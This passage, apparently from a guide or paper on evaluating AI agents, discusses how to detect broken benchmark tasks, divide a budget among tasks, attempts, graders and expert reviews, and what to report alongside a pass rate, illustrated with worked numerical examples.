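This test finds only some faults. A task that every agent fails has no variation to correlate with anything, so the method can't identify it as broken. It would have missed the Vuls task in SWE-bench Pro, which no agent passed until somebody corrected the instructions. The method can also flag a sound task that needs a skill the rest of the benchmark doesn't, because it assumes that one ability explains all the results. Statistical models can help choose which tasks experts should inspect, but the experts still have to decide whether a task is broken.

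### Dividing a budget

Adding tasks usually increases the precision of a benchmark score more than adding attempts at the same tasks. Mustahsan and colleagues compare two ways of dividing 400 attempts among tasks when the variance between tasks is five times the variance within them. Four attempts at each of 100 tasks give a standard error 68% lower than 40 attempts at each of 10 tasks.

New tasks also cost money to write and check. If an evaluator wants to generalise to similar tasks, survey statistics gives the best number of attempts per task as roughly

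√((variance within tasks / variance between tasks) × (cost of a new task / cost of an attempt))

In the example, the first ratio is 0.26, so if preparing a task costs 40 times as much as running an attempt, about three attempts per task are best for estimating the pass rate. Measuring reliability requires at least two attempts per task, even when new tasks are free.

When the set of tasks is fixed, extra attempts should go to tasks whose results vary. *ProfBench* (2025) uses trial runs to find the professional tasks with the most variable scores and gives them more attempts. In the example, making two attempts at each of the 80 stable tasks and 42 at each of the 20 mixed ones would cut the standard error from 0.7 to 0.35 points with the same 1,000 attempts. Each task must still count equally in the average. The evaluator would have to find the mixed tasks first, and two identical results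 don't prove that a task is stable.

Using more benchmarks can be better value than using more tasks from one benchmark. Hardy and colleagues project that spreading the same number of tasks over nine benchmarks would raise their coefficient for ranking models across different kinds of work from 0.44 to 0.75. They also estimate that 14 tasks from each benchmark would reach about 0.71 for $8,144, compared with more than $47,000 for the full set. These savings apply to rankings, and 14 tasks would give only a rough estimate of an agent's ability at any one kind of work.

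How the evaluator picks a subset of tasks also matters. *How Many Tasks Are Enough for Agent Benchmark Decisions?* (2026) replays published results to see how often a subset leaves a comparison between agents unresolved. With three quarters of the tasks in SWE-bench Lite, a smaller version of SWE-bench, the share of unresolved comparisons fell below the 25% target when the subset had to include at least one task from every software project, but not when it had to include tasks from each project in proportion to the project's size.

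Graders can add more variation than repeated runs. On two further benchmarks at Meta, Shahidi and colleagues attribute 65% to 73% of the variation in scores to the task, 11% to 24% to the grader and almost none to repeated runs, even though up to one verdict in six changed between identical runs. A grader from a different model family ranked the agents in the same order but scored them about 11.5 points higher. On these benchmarks, adding another grader would have been more informative than adding another run.

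*CyclicJudge* (2026) suggests a way to use several judges without having all of them grade every attempt. One judge grades each new attempt, and the judges take turns. Their differences in strictness then cancel in the average, but errors that all the judges share remain.

Expert reviews come out of the same budget. Suppose an attempt in the 100-task example costs $1, a review costs $20 and the evaluator has $3,400. Spending everything on attempts would buy 34 per task and reduce the standard error for these tasks to 0.4 points, but leave all 18 misjudged tasks undetected. Running only ten attempts per task would leave enough for 120 reviews. The evaluator could then review one random attempt from each of the 80 tasks with uniform verdicts, and one pass and one fail from each of the 20 mixed tasks. This would find all 18 misjudged tasks, with a standard error of 0.7 points.

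In contrast, 200 reviews spread at random over the 1,000 attempts would leave about 11 tasks with no review. Spreading reviews over tasks works well here because a grading error on one attempt at a task recurs in every attempt at that task with the same verdict. With real agents, a test may accept both a correct edit and a faulty one for the same task, so some reviews should go to second and third attempts.

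### What to report beside the pass rate

A report on the invented evaluation could give the following figures.

| What to report | In the example |
|---|---|
| Pass rate, tasks and attempts | 60% on 100 tasks, ten attempts each |
| Standard error for these tasks and for similar ones | 0.7 and 4.4 points |
| Tasks that passed always, sometimes and never | 50, 20 and 30 |
| Number of expert reviews and how the attempts were chosen | 120, one at random for each verdict a task received |
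| Correct and incorrect work that the checkpoint accepted | 86% and 24% |
| Success rate after review | 58% |
| Tasks the agent can do, and its success rate on them | 68 tasks, 85% |

The last three rows depend on the reviewers' definition of correct work, so the report should state that definition and how often two reviewers of the same attempt agreed. It should also give the scaffold, the limits on time and cost, and the number of attempts that crashed or timed out. Publishing the verdict on every attempt would let other researchers compare agents task by task and recalculate the results when somebody finds another broken task.
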